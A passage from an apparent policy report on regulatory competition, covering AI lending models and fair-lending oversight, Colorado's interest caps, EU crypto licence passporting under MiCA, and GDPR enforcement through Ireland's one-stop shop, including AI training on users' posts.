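The Bureau published some of Upstart's results in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and gave approved borrowers average interest rates that were 16% lower. If the traditional model would approve 40 people in 100 at an average rate of 25%, Upstart's would approve about 51 at 21%. Approvals rose in every racial and ethnic group that the company tested. But Upstart ran the comparison itself, and the Bureau didn't repeat it. Upstart had also built the traditional model for the comparison, so the figures don't show how Upstart's decisions compare with those of an actual bank.

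*Invisible Primes* (2022), by Marco Di Maggio and colleagues, later reached a similar conclusion from a fintech lender's records. It found that the people who gained most from alternative data had low credit scores and short credit histories but seldom defaulted. The study is more informative than Upstart's findings because it tracked what borrowers later did, though it too depended on a company for the data and for the traditional model.

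In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested loan quotes on Upstart's website for two invented applicants who differed only in their university. The graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years than the graduate of New York University. Upstart agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its lending. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at substantially lower rates than white ones. Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how to decide whether a fairer model was accurate enough to replace the existing one.

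The Bureau renewed the letter for three years in 2020 but ended it in June 2022 at Upstart's request. Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the Bureau needed time to review them. A regulator's permission covers the product it has examined, but an AI company may want to change its product every few months. Utah could have the same problem if Doctronic wants to update its software faster than doctors can check it.

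Upstart kept growing without its no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. By 2025 more than 100 banks and credit unions were using it, and software handled over 90% of its loans from application to approval without human involvement, by the company's count. Zest AI and others sell similar models. Most lenders that adopted them had no letter of their own, and competitors could see Upstart's growth without reading the Bureau's figures, so Upstart's letter is weak evidence that one regulator's permission shifted the industry.

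Federal pressure on such models has since weakened. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on *disparate impact*, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another, whatever the lender intended. That November the Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its main rule on lending discrimination. Lending models are especially likely to have a disparate impact, because they can rely on substitutes for race that nobody chose.

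Unlike Michigan's old interest cap, a state's discrimination law can still apply to an outside lender that does business there, because the 1978 ruling concerns only interest. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which counted against Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects.

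### Bank partnerships and Colorado

Upstart and many other online lenders have relied on banks to make their loans. The online company finds and assesses the customer, a partner such as Cross River Bank in New Jersey makes the loan, and the bank often sells it soon afterwards. The bank's home state sets the maximum interest rate, as Nebraska did for Minnesotans in 1978. Critics call this "rent-a-bank" lending, because a company can pay a bank to avoid the state caps it would otherwise have to obey.

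A 2015 court ruling shows what borrowers might lose without these partnerships. A federal appeals court in New York decided that a company that buys a loan from a national bank can't always rely on the bank's right to charge borrowers in other states the interest rates its home state allows. Colleen Honigsberg, Robert Jackson and Richard Squire (2017) compared online lending in the affected states with lending elsewhere. After the ruling, lenders made fewer and smaller loans to people with weak credit in the affected states. The state rate caps stopped some of these people from borrowing, though they may have been better off without the loans.

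Colorado decided in 2023 to use the 1980 opt-out, so that its own interest caps would apply to loans made in the state by state-chartered banks from elsewhere. Three trade groups sued. They argued that a bank makes a loan where it approves the loan and pays out the money, which would leave Colorado able to cap rates for few banks other than its own. A federal judge agreed in June 2024 and blocked the law for the groups' members. In November 2025 an appeals court reversed that decision two to one, holding that a loan counts as made in Colorado if either the lender or the borrower is there.

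The dispute is again over the word "located", and this time the borrower's state won. If the ruling stands, other states can limit a permissive neighbour's influence by passing a similar law, though Iowa was the only other state that had opted out when Colorado acted. The opt-out does not cover national banks, which can still export their rates under *Marquette*. An online lender that loses its partner in New Jersey could look for a national bank instead.

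## Crypto licences in the European Union: one state's approval valid in all

A crypto firm licensed by one national regulator may serve customers in all 27 EU member states, and the other 26 regulators have no say in whether it gets the licence. Member states cannot opt out of this arrangement. Colorado, by contrast, could apply its interest caps to banks from other states, but only because Congress had let states opt out of the home-state rule.

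The law behind this is the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023). Its rules for exchanges and other crypto service providers took effect on 30 December 2024. Firms already operating legally under national rules had up to 18 months, until mid-2026, to get a MiCA licence.

### How the passport works

A firm applies to the regulator of a country where it has a registered office and does at least part of its business. Its managers must run it from the EU, and at least one director must live in the EU. According to Article 59 in ESMA's online rulebook, it doesn't need an office in any other country it serves.

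To sell in other EU countries, the firm tells its home regulator which countries it wants to serve, with what services and from what date. The regulator has ten working days to pass this on to those countries and to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator. Under Article 65 in ESMA's rulebook, the firm may start 15 days after sending the information, or sooner if it hears that the regulator has passed it on. The other countries are notified, but the firm doesn't need their approval. Financiers call this right to sell across the EU a *passport*.

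The passport, which lets a crypto firm licensed in one EU state operate in all of them, spares firms and regulators much duplicated work, since a trading app is much the same in Lisbon and Helsinki. It also means that one regulator's mistake can affect customers in every member state. If an unsafe firm had a 5% chance of getting past any one regulator, and the regulators made their mistakes independently, a firm that applied in all 27 states would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one licence.

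| Rule | How the firm applies | Chance of at least one licence | Countries it reaches on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passport | To all 27 regulators | 75% | 1.35 |
| Passport | To one regulator, picked at random | 5% | 1.35 |
| Passport | To one after another until somebody agrees | 75% | 20 |
| Passport | To one known to be lenient, with a 50% chance | 50% | 13.5 |

If firms picked their regulator at random, the passport, which makes one state's approval valid in all, would not change the average number of countries exposed. A firm would be less likely to get in anywhere, but approval would let it into every member state. The danger comes from letting firms choose. Regulators talk to each other, so a firm that three of them had refused would have trouble with a fourth, but a firm that already knows which regulator is lenient needs to apply only once.

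A passport spreads a practice by law, as exported interest rates do in the United States. A firm with a Maltese licence can sign up French customers without anyone in France being persuaded or pressured to allow it. The number of countries where such a firm operates is therefore no evidence that their officials have come to accept how Malta licensed it.

### Malta's early licences

Malta, the EU's smallest country, issued MiCA licences to the exchanges OKX and Crypto.com on 27 January 2025, four weeks after the rules took effect. CoinGeek reports that no other country was as quick. Malta had regulated crypto firms under its own law since 2018, and some firms licensed under that law could use their old licence as a shortcut to a MiCA licence, according to *'Like Ordering McDonald's:' Malta's MiCA Fast-Track Draws Oversight Concerns*.

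Other regulators complained in closed meetings at ESMA. In June 2025 Howcroft and O'Donnell reported for Reuters that France's securities regulator, the AMF, had publicly warned of a "regulatory race to the bottom". A senior official from another regulator worried about accepting licences from countries with few supervisory staff, citing Malta as an example. The Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) replied that it had issued four licences and could work fast because it knew the industry.

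### What ESMA faulted

In April 2025 ESMA's board ordered a fast-track peer review, in which a committee examined how Malta's MFSA had licensed and supervised one firm. ESMA published a summary on 10 July without naming the firm. According to *ESMA Peer Review Finds Malta's MFSA Rushed Crypto Firm Authorisation Under MiCA* (Low, 2025), the MFSA fully met expectations for its staff and resources, largely met them for supervising the firm after licensing it, and only partially met them for the decision to grant the licence.

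The committee found that the MFSA had not properly assessed several risks:

- the firm's plans for growth and for taking on customers
- possible conflicts of interest
- how the firm was governed
- its computer systems and its arrangements for holding customers' assets

The firm also had not finished fixing the faults behind earlier enforcement cases, and other cases were still open when the MFSA granted the licence. HSF Kramer, a law firm, describes these as money-laundering cases. The committee couldn't see why the MFSA hadn't made the firm fix the main problems first. A regulator has most influence before it grants a licence, because the firm can't start until the regulator is satisfied. Afterwards, the firm can take on customers in 27 countries while it fixes its problems.

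Malta got its best mark for staffing, so the review doesn't support the official's concern about staff. Its regulator had enough qualified people to find the problems but approved the firm anyway. That looks more like a decision about priorities than a lack of capacity, although one licence can't establish a pattern. This was also the first peer review under MiCA, so nobody could say whether other regulators would have scored better.

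ESMA addressed its advice to every national regulator. Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* lists the points, which include judging a firm's business plan by how large it expects to become and checking that the firm can block malicious transactions after a hack. Regulators could therefore learn from an outlier's failure while most of them were still handling their own applications.

### The call for a central supervisor

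On 15 September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian financial regulators (the AMF, FMA and Consob) asked for a change in the law. Their *European Crypto-Asset Markets' Framework* reports that the ten largest platforms handle 90% of crypto trading and tend to serve the whole EU from a single member state. The three regulators accept that this is legitimate, but think it encourages countries to compete by being lenient. They write that efforts to make national regulators apply the rules alike reach their limits "quickly" and cost everyone a lot.

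They therefore want ESMA to license, supervise and punish the most significant firms itself. The European Central Bank already supervises the largest banks in the euro area directly, and under MiCA the European Banking Authority supervises the issuers of the most significant stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value.

The same day, the AMF's president, Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, said in Reuters' *Exclusive-France threatens to block crypto licence 'passporting' in EU regulatory fight* (2025) that crypto platforms were shopping around Europe for "a weak link", and that France might refuse to honour some licences from other countries. She compared refusal to an "atomic weapon" that France was holding in reserve, and said it would be legally very complex and bad for the single market. Neither she nor the three regulators, in their paper, named a firm that had shopped for a lenient regulator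 or a country that had misapplied the rules.

France also has its own interests. ESMA is based in Paris, and French officials have long wanted it to have more power. One person familiar with Luxembourg's thinking told Howcroft and O'Donnell that some critics were acting out of self-interest in a race to attract crypto firms. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Austria and Italy, which would give up powers to an agency based in another country.

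### Malta's reply

Malta accepted the review's recommendations but rejected the idea that it was lax. In a statement on the day the review was published, the MFSA (2025) said it was largely meeting expectations. Christopher Buttigieg, its head of supervision, told BusinessNow.mt that Malta had more than 180 registered crypto companies when it began licensing them under its own law in 2020, and that only 13 obtained a licence. The authority's staff had grown from 230 in 2018 to 550. The MFSA had set itself a deadline of the end of September 2025 to carry out all of ESMA's recommendations.

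This record is good evidence against the charge that Malta will license anyone, but it doesn't explain why the MFSA didn't wait for the firm to put its affairs in order. Buttigieg also said the changes would make Malta better at both supervising firms and attracting them. The crypto industry came to Malta after the government decided in 2017 to make the underlying technology a new pillar of the economy. A regulator in that position gains from a reputation for quality, as Ralph Winter argued about company law, but keeping a large exchange waiting hurts it at home, while most of the customers at risk live elsewhere.

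### Forum shopping or expertise?

By mid-2025, Germany had issued 12 licences, the Netherlands 11 and Malta five, by CoinGeek's count. Malta had issued far more per person than Germany, with roughly one licence for every 110,000 inhabitants compared with one for every 7 million. But a firm can serve customers across the EU from the state that licensed it, so a small country with experienced regulators could have many licences without being lenient.

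The size of the firms matters more than their number if ten platforms do most of the business. OKX, Crypto.com and Gemini got their licences in Malta, and Coinbase got its licence in Luxembourg, the second-smallest member state. Coinbase had about 200 employees in Europe and planned to hire just over 20 people in Luxembourg by the end of 2025, so its existing presence there can't have been the main attraction. However, these examples come from news coverage, and journalists had more reason to write about a large firm choosing Malta than one choosing Frankfurt.

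Gemini's move from Ireland to Malta is the closest thing to a documented case of forum shopping. In 2023 it announced, with the Irish prime minister present, that Dublin would be its European headquarters, but it moved the headquarters to Malta in early 2025 (Irish Examiner, *Winklevoss brothers' crypto firm which swapped Ireland for Malta*). Also in 2023, the governor of Ireland's central bank compared crypto to a Ponzi scheme. Malta's regulator, by contrast, welcomed the industry. That may have meant easier terms for Gemini, or only a faster and better-informed hearing, the benefit that Rosen suggested for American banks that switched supervisors.

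In February 2026, the AMF's president counted 150 licensed firms in the EU, about 100 of which had a passport (*Keynote speech by Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, AMF Chair*, 2026). France had issued 13 licences, so French officials had vetted fewer than one in ten of the firms that could serve French customers or could soon arrange to.

Three kinds of data would help more than licence counts, which won't settle the question: how many firms withdrew an application or were likely to be refused in one country and then got a licence in another, how long each regulator took, and what conditions it attached. If Malta's licences were quick because its staff already knew the firms, firms new to Malta should have waited about as long there as anywhere else.

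### Where the proposal stands

By the time of that speech, the European Commission had proposed moving supervision to ESMA as part of a wider capital markets package. Barbat-Layani welcomed the proposal and repeated that France could not rule out challenging passports. She also said having to do so would be a "serious collective failure", according to PYMNTS.

Several governments were sceptical, and it took finance ministers until 9 October 2026 to agree on a common position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Savings and investments union* (2026). Most press coverage was about stock exchanges and clearing houses, but the Austrian finance ministry's statement, APA-OTS's *Marterbauer* (2026), lists significant crypto firms among those that ESMA is to supervise directly. In it, the ministry calls the deal a compromise that respects national regulators' role and admits that Austria didn't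 get everything it wanted.

The ministers' agreement is only a negotiating position, so national regulators still grant the licences. Talks with the European Parliament come next, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). On 7 December a committee of the Parliament adopted a position that goes further than the ministers' and would put all EU clearing houses and central securities depositories under ESMA (Paperjam, *Le Parlement européen veut élargir les pouvoirs de l'Esma*). The Commission has also asked the industry whether MiCA as a whole is still fit for purpose (Cyprus Mail, *EU launches consultation on future of crypto regulation*, 2026). Because the transition period ended in the summer, ESMA would mostly inherit firms that national regulators had already approved if it took over licensing.

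### What each remedy costs

Peer review is the mildest remedy, and it leaves the passport intact. It led Malta to change its procedures within months. But it happens after a licence is granted, and ESMA can only recommend changes. It is also slow. The Malta review took about three months and covered one firm, so reviewing 150 firms one at a time would take more than 37 years. Even routine coordination between regulators takes "hours and hours", Barbat-Layani said.

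A right to refuse would give each country back its veto, but it would harm sound firms. If each of the other 26 regulators independently had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a good firm, the firm would have only a 26% chance of getting into all of them. The strictest regulator would decide who could serve the whole EU, and countries could use refusals to protect their own exchanges or to retaliate. France's threat to refuse may be more useful than the right itself, since it gives governments that oppose a central supervisor a worse alternative to consider, though the threat weakens each time France repeats it without acting.

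With a central supervisor, firms could no longer choose their regulator. If ESMA made mistakes as often as the average national regulator in the example, an unsafe firm would again reach 1.35 countries on average, compared with 20 if it could shop around. Evidence from American banks also suggests that federal examiners are tougher, because they have no local economy to protect.

Central supervision would, however, leave the EU with less variety among regulators. If ESMA came to share the Irish governor's opinion of crypto, a firm like Gemini could no longer move to a regulator that disagreed. ESMA would also have to build up the specialist staff that Malta spent years training. If ESMA supervised only significant firms, smaller ones could still choose their regulator, so the French, Austrian and Italian regulators want ESMA to be able to take over supervision of individual smaller firms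 that are risky enough.

Some global platforms get an EU licence for a broker that only passes customers' orders to an exchange outside the EU. MiCA's protections may not apply there, and European regulators, even ESMA, can't see the resulting trades. The three regulators want brokers to use only exchanges under MiCA or equivalent rules. Without that rule, a firm that can no longer choose Europe's most lenient regulator could still run its exchange from a more lenient country outside the EU.

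## Data protection in the European Union: one lead regulator per company

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives each company one main regulator, an arrangement officials call the *one-stop shop*. The law has applied since May 2018 and covers almost any use of information about identifiable people, including the posts and photographs that companies use to train AI. The other regulators can object to the main regulator's decisions and outvote it, which they couldn't do over Malta's crypto licences. The GDPR is therefore a test of whether a vote among regulators can stop one lenient home-state regulator from setting the norm for everyone.

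### From complaint to binding vote

The one-stop shop applies when a company handles people's data in several member states.

1. The company's *main establishment* determines its lead regulator. This is normally its central office in the EU, or another EU office if managers there decide how the company uses data and can carry out those decisions.
2. The lead regulator investigates, either after a complaint or on its own initiative. People can complain to the regulator in their own country, which passes the complaint on.
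3. The lead regulator sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection".
4. If the lead regulator rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators sit together. The Board needs a two-thirds majority, or a simple majority if it can't reach two-thirds in time.
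5. The lead regulator issues the final decision and must follow the Board on every disputed point. The company can appeal in that country's courts.

If a company has no main establishment in the EU, any national regulator can act against it. The French regulator fined Google €50 million on this basis in January 2019. Google had its European headquarters in Dublin, but the regulator found that the Irish company didn't make the decisions about the data in question, according to a post published by NYU. By 2023 Ireland was the lead regulator for Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, according to *5 years* (2023), a report from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group.

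Other regulators can outvote the lead regulator only after it has produced a draft decision, so if it is slow to investigate, they mostly have to wait. They can act alone in an emergency, but only in their own country and for up to three months. Norway did this against Meta's targeted advertising in July 2023, and that October the Board extended the ban across the European Economic Area.

The Irish regulator has also settled most cross-border complaints without a formal ruling, including 83% of those up to 2022, according to ICCL. In 2025 it concluded 208 such complaints, 163 by settlement and six by decision, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026). A settlement can help people besides the complainant. The regulator's *Case Studies Cross-border Complaints* describes one complaint that led Tinder to give all its users better information. But a settlement usually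 leaves open whether the company broke the law, so other companies learn little about what they may do.

### WhatsApp's fine

In December 2018 the Irish regulator began investigating whether WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later the regulator sent its peers a draft decision proposing a fine of between €30 million and €50 million, according to Erdem & Erdem's *Newsletter-2021* (2021).

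Several regulators objected, and one dispute concerned people who had never joined WhatsApp. The app collected phone numbers from its users' address books and converted non-users' numbers into shortened codes through a method called lossy hashing. Ireland's draft treated the codes as anonymous. The Polish regulator pointed out that if the method didn't guarantee anonymity, WhatsApp would have to give more people an explanation and would deserve a different penalty. In July 2021 the Board ruled that the codes were personal data, found further violations and told Ireland to raise the fine. Ireland set it at €225 million, up from the €30 million to €50 million it had originally proposed.

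The Board increased two other Meta fines even more.

| Case | Ireland's proposal | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy information, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Advertising on Facebook and Instagram, 2022 | €28–36 million | €390 million |
| Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

In the third case, according to ICCL's *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023), the Board wrote that imposing no fine "does not comply with the GDPR".

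WhatsApp appealed in Ireland and also sued the Board in the EU's General Court. That court dismissed the case in December 2022, reasoning that the Board had taken only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge Ireland's final decision instead. On 10 February 2026 the EU's highest court overturned that ruling, holding that the Board's decision directly concerned WhatsApp because Ireland had no discretion to depart from it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). More than seven years after the investigation began, the case went back to the General Court, which had not yet considered whether WhatsApp broke the law.

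The ruling is fair to companies, since a body that can multiply a fine should have to defend its reasons in court. The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* quotes WhatsApp calling the Board an "unelected authority". But the ruling also makes it slower to overrule a lenient regulator, because a company can now fight the Board in one court and the national regulator in another. *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions* (Healy and Hunt, 2026) lists four more challenges by Meta companies that should now go ahead. They concern the other two fines in the table, a €5.5 million fine on WhatsApp, and the advertising ban that began in Norway.

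### Ireland sues the Board

Ireland's regulator has also taken the Board to court. In 2018 people in Belgium, Germany and Austria complained, with help from the privacy group noyb, that Meta used their data without valid consent. Ireland's draft decisions largely sided with Meta. In late 2022 the Board told Ireland to withdraw those findings and investigate further. Ireland issued new decisions but refused to investigate further, arguing that the Board "does not have a general supervision role akin to national courts" (quoted in IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*).

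The General Court rejected all three of Ireland's claims on 29 January 2025 and ordered it to pay the Board's legal costs. The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board* (2025) reports the court's view that the Board can order a new investigation when the file contains too little for a full analysis. The ruling closes one gap in the one-stop shop, because a lead regulator can no longer keep an issue from its peers by leaving it out of the investigation. It doesn't make the process faster, and Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told The Brussels Times (*Personal data*) that the case was "back to square one".

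### €4 billion in fines, €20 million collected

Ireland has imposed about €4.04 billion in GDPR fines, almost four times as much as France, which ranks second. It also issued eight of the ten largest fines, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer*. These totals are the simplest evidence against the charge of leniency, but they include the Board's increases. If the fines in the three cases in the table had been set at the highest figures Ireland proposed, its total would be about €2.3 billion, still roughly twice France's.

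Ireland's Data Protection Commission has collected very little of the money it has imposed in fines. Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026) puts the amount collected from large technology companies at €17.5 million. The commission's online list, *Fines*, shows that nearly all of this came from two fines, €17 million from Meta and €450,000 from Twitter. Every other large fine on a technology company is under appeal. The commission has collected about €20 million in total, with most of the remainder coming from smaller organisations, including banks and county councils.

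The gap exists mainly because Irish law does not require anyone to pay a fine until a court confirms it. The regulator told The Irish Times that it considered none of the fines uncollectable (*Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026). Still, companies benefit from the delay. If WhatsApp earned 4% a year on €225 million for five years, it would make about €49 million, close to the top of the range that Ireland first proposed for its fine. An appeal is therefore worth filing even if it will probably fail, unless a court adds interest.

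### Why companies chose Ireland

Ireland cut its corporate tax rate from 36% to 12.5% by 2003, the year Google arrived. When Facebook announced its Dublin office, it cited the city's multilingual workers and the government's tax incentives (Knights, *Facebook heads for the Emerald Isle*). The one-stop shop did not exist until 2018, so neither company can have come for it.

Regulation may still have given companies a reason to stay in Ireland and move more of their business there. Mirani reported in *How a bureaucrat in a struggling country at the edge of Europe* that by late 2013 Facebook had put all its users outside North America, 990 million people, under contract with its Irish subsidiary. The Irish regulator then had 30 staff and a budget of €2 million. Peter Schaar, a former German data protection commissioner, said in 2015 that Facebook had come for lax data protection rather than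 low taxes (Newstalk's *Of course Facebook would go to a country with the lowest levels*, 2015). Stephen Deadman, a Facebook privacy officer, also said regulation was one of the attractions, but because people saw Ireland's standards as high (The Irish Times' *Ireland's regulatory reputation encouraged Facebook HQ*). Both statements are weak evidence, because Schaar was guessing at Facebook's motives and no company would announce that it had picked a weak regulator.

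Facebook cared who the regulator was. In June 2014 its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, talked with Ireland's prime minister, Enda Kenny, about who would be the next Irish data protection commissioner, according to *Facebook's vassal state*, a blog post retelling an Irish Independent report. The meeting doesn't show that Sandberg influenced the choice. Critics raised the question of the company's influence again in October 2025, when Niamh Sweeney, who had worked for Meta, became one of Ireland's three commissioners. Schrems called it "mind-blowing" that a former Meta lobbyist had joined the regulator (IAPP's *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (2026)).

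TikTok fits the forum-shopping charge better than Facebook does, because the Dutch and French regulators were already investigating it when it set up its European headquarters in Ireland in July 2020. Ireland became its lead regulator that December. But if the company was looking for leniency, it did not get it. Ireland fined TikTok €345 million in 2023 and €530 million in 2025, though TikTok has appealed against both fines.

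### Ireland's defence

Billy Hawkes, the commissioner until 2014, told Mirani that people misunderstood his office when they called it a light-touch regulator. He preferred to tell companies what he expected and keep his legal powers in reserve, because large companies can afford fines without changing their behaviour. His successor, Helen Dixon, blamed the law for many of the delays. The GDPR set no detailed procedure for cross-border cases, so regulators used their own national rules and argued "at every single step" (Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues*). Dixon also complained that some colleagues confused data protection with resentment of Irish taxes (Law Society of Ireland's *EU data meetings sometimes 'politicised'*).

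Lack of money is a weaker excuse than it used to be. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and €29.1 million in funding that year (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026). ICCL argued in 2023 that funding was not the main problem, since Ireland's budget was already among the EU's five largest. A legal article, *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025), still describes the office as understaffed. Both may be right, because few other regulators oversee so many of the world's largest companies.

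The best evidence of leniency is how often Ireland's peers have corrected it. ICCL counted eight Irish decisions in cross-border investigations up to early 2023 and found that the Board had overruled six of them (75%). The Board had overruled only one other country, and only once. Part of this reflects Ireland's caseload, since few regulators object to a fine on a small business. The Board's chair, Anu Talus, said in 2023 that regulators had decided about 900 cross-border cases, and The Irish Times' *Disputes among national watchdogs over Big Tech fines are no problem* (2023) notes that the largest were the contentious ones.

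Luxembourg is a fairer comparison because it is the lead regulator for Amazon. It fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and by ICCL's count the Board had never overruled it. So a small country that depends on foreign companies need not be lenient towards them. Whatever Meta's reasons for choosing Dublin, most of Ireland's peers thought its draft decisions on the company were too mild.

### Where France could act alone

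National regulators can enforce cookie rules without going through a company's lead regulator, because the requirement that websites ask before tracking visitors comes from an older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, which the one-stop shop doesn't cover. On 31 December 2021 the French regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. Google then changed its cookie banner throughout the EU.

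*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to follow 11,364 European websites from 2018 to 2024. Among sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering a "reject" button rose from 3% to 31%. The number of French sites with one rose by 16% in the first months after the fines and by another 22% by September 2022. Across countries, compliance was correlated with the number of cookie cases the regulator had brought (0.42) and more strongly with whether it had published guidance (0.62).

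Such correlations can't separate the effect of the regulator's work from that of public concern about privacy, which could produce both active regulators and better banners. The archives also missed about half of the banners, and Toubiana works for the French regulator. But the same rise occurred in Slovakia, where the study found no cookie cases and 43% of banners had a reject button by 2024. This suggests a spillover from stricter countries. The Irish share, 40%, was also above the average.

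This is the Brussels effect inside the EU, since Google evidently did not think a separate banner for France was worth the trouble. Facebook at first treated France differently but later adopted similar changes elsewhere.

### Training AI on Europeans' posts

In 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts and pictures. It relied on *legitimate interest* instead of asking for consent. This ground in the GDPR lets an organisation use personal data if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and people's interests and rights do not outweigh that purpose. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries. On 14 June, Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator.

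Ireland could have settled the matter with Meta and waited for objections. Instead it asked the Board for an opinion that would apply to every AI developer. The Board answered in December 2024:

- A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators must check this case by case.
- Developers may rely on legitimate interest if they pass its three tests. It matters whether people could reasonably have expected their data to end up in a model, and safeguards such as an easy way to object can tip the balance.
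- If a developer trained a model unlawfully, later use of the model may be unlawful too, unless the developer has made it properly anonymous.

The opinion did not determine whether Meta's plan was legal. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead, with clearer notices, a simpler objection form and filters to remove identifying details. The Irish regulator noted these changes and asked for a report on how well they worked, but did not stop the training, which began on 27 May after an 11-month wait.

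A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency order against the training, but the court refused on 23 May. In its preliminary view, Meta had a legitimate interest, no milder method would have worked as well, and users could object or make their posts private. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had also begun emergency proceedings, but dropped them days later in favour of a common European approach. He had the legal power to act alone for three months, but did not want to leave Germany with a rule that nobody else followed.

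X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok in May 2024 without asking first, through a setting that many users discovered only in July. In August the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order, the first time it had used this power. X agreed to stop using the data it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and made that commitment permanent in September. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's training, separate from the scandal over Grok's images.

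Ireland was not clearly the permissive outlier in either case. Its regulator made Meta wait, took X to court and sought its peers' agreement before approving anything. The outcome was still permissive, because companies may train on public posts unless the author objects. Someone who objects after training can keep new posts out of later models, but can do little about models that Meta has already built.

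### Italy, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy has been a strict outlier. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing no legal basis for training, inaccurate answers about real people and no age checks. OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU at the time, so Italy didn't need to wait for a lead regulator. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check, fuller privacy information and a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data for training.

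No other EU country blocked ChatGPT, but other regulators took up Italy's questions. France and Spain opened investigations, and within two weeks the Board had set up a task force so that regulators could share their findings. Their response looks more like learning than competitive pressure, since a country gains no business by investigating OpenAI. OpenAI changed its conduct more than regulators changed their rules, and it chose to offer its objection form outside Italy too.

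In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. By then the company had set up its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Garante passed the file to the Irish regulator to deal with any continuing violations. Under the one-stop shop, a company can end a strict regulator's control over its future conduct by opening a head office in another member state, provided the office really makes the decisions.

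DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous in January 2025 for a cheap and capable chatbot. The Garante asked what data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. This time other regulators did more than ask questions. South Korea's regulator had new downloads suspended from February until April, and in June Berlin's commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

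Other regulators may not have been following Italy. DeepSeek's app spread worldwide in the same week, and its storage of data in China worried many governments, so regulators had a common reason to act. Ireland sent DeepSeek questions within days of Italy. Berlin turned to the app stores because DeepSeek, like Clearview AI, had little in Europe for regulators to seize.

### Deadlines, and a looser law on training

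In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on procedure in cross-border cases. It will apply from April 2027 and sets common rules on which complaints regulators must accept and when companies and complainants can present their arguments. A lead regulator will normally have 15 months to send its peers a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases.

These deadlines should help most with cases that regulators leave untouched for years, which the Board could not act on. They would have made little difference to the WhatsApp case. Ireland took about 24 months to produce its draft decision, within the 27 months that the new rules allow for a complex case, and most of the delay since then has been in the courts.

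The same month, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR itself. The proposal would narrow the definition of personal data and state explicitly that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, though people would keep a right to object. It would also let browsers send a person's cookie choices to websites automatically, which Dimova and colleagues support. Legislators had not adopted the proposal as of June 2026. If they adopt the clause on AI, regulators in Hamburg or Rome will find it much harder to argue that training on people's posts requires consent, whichever country leads the case.
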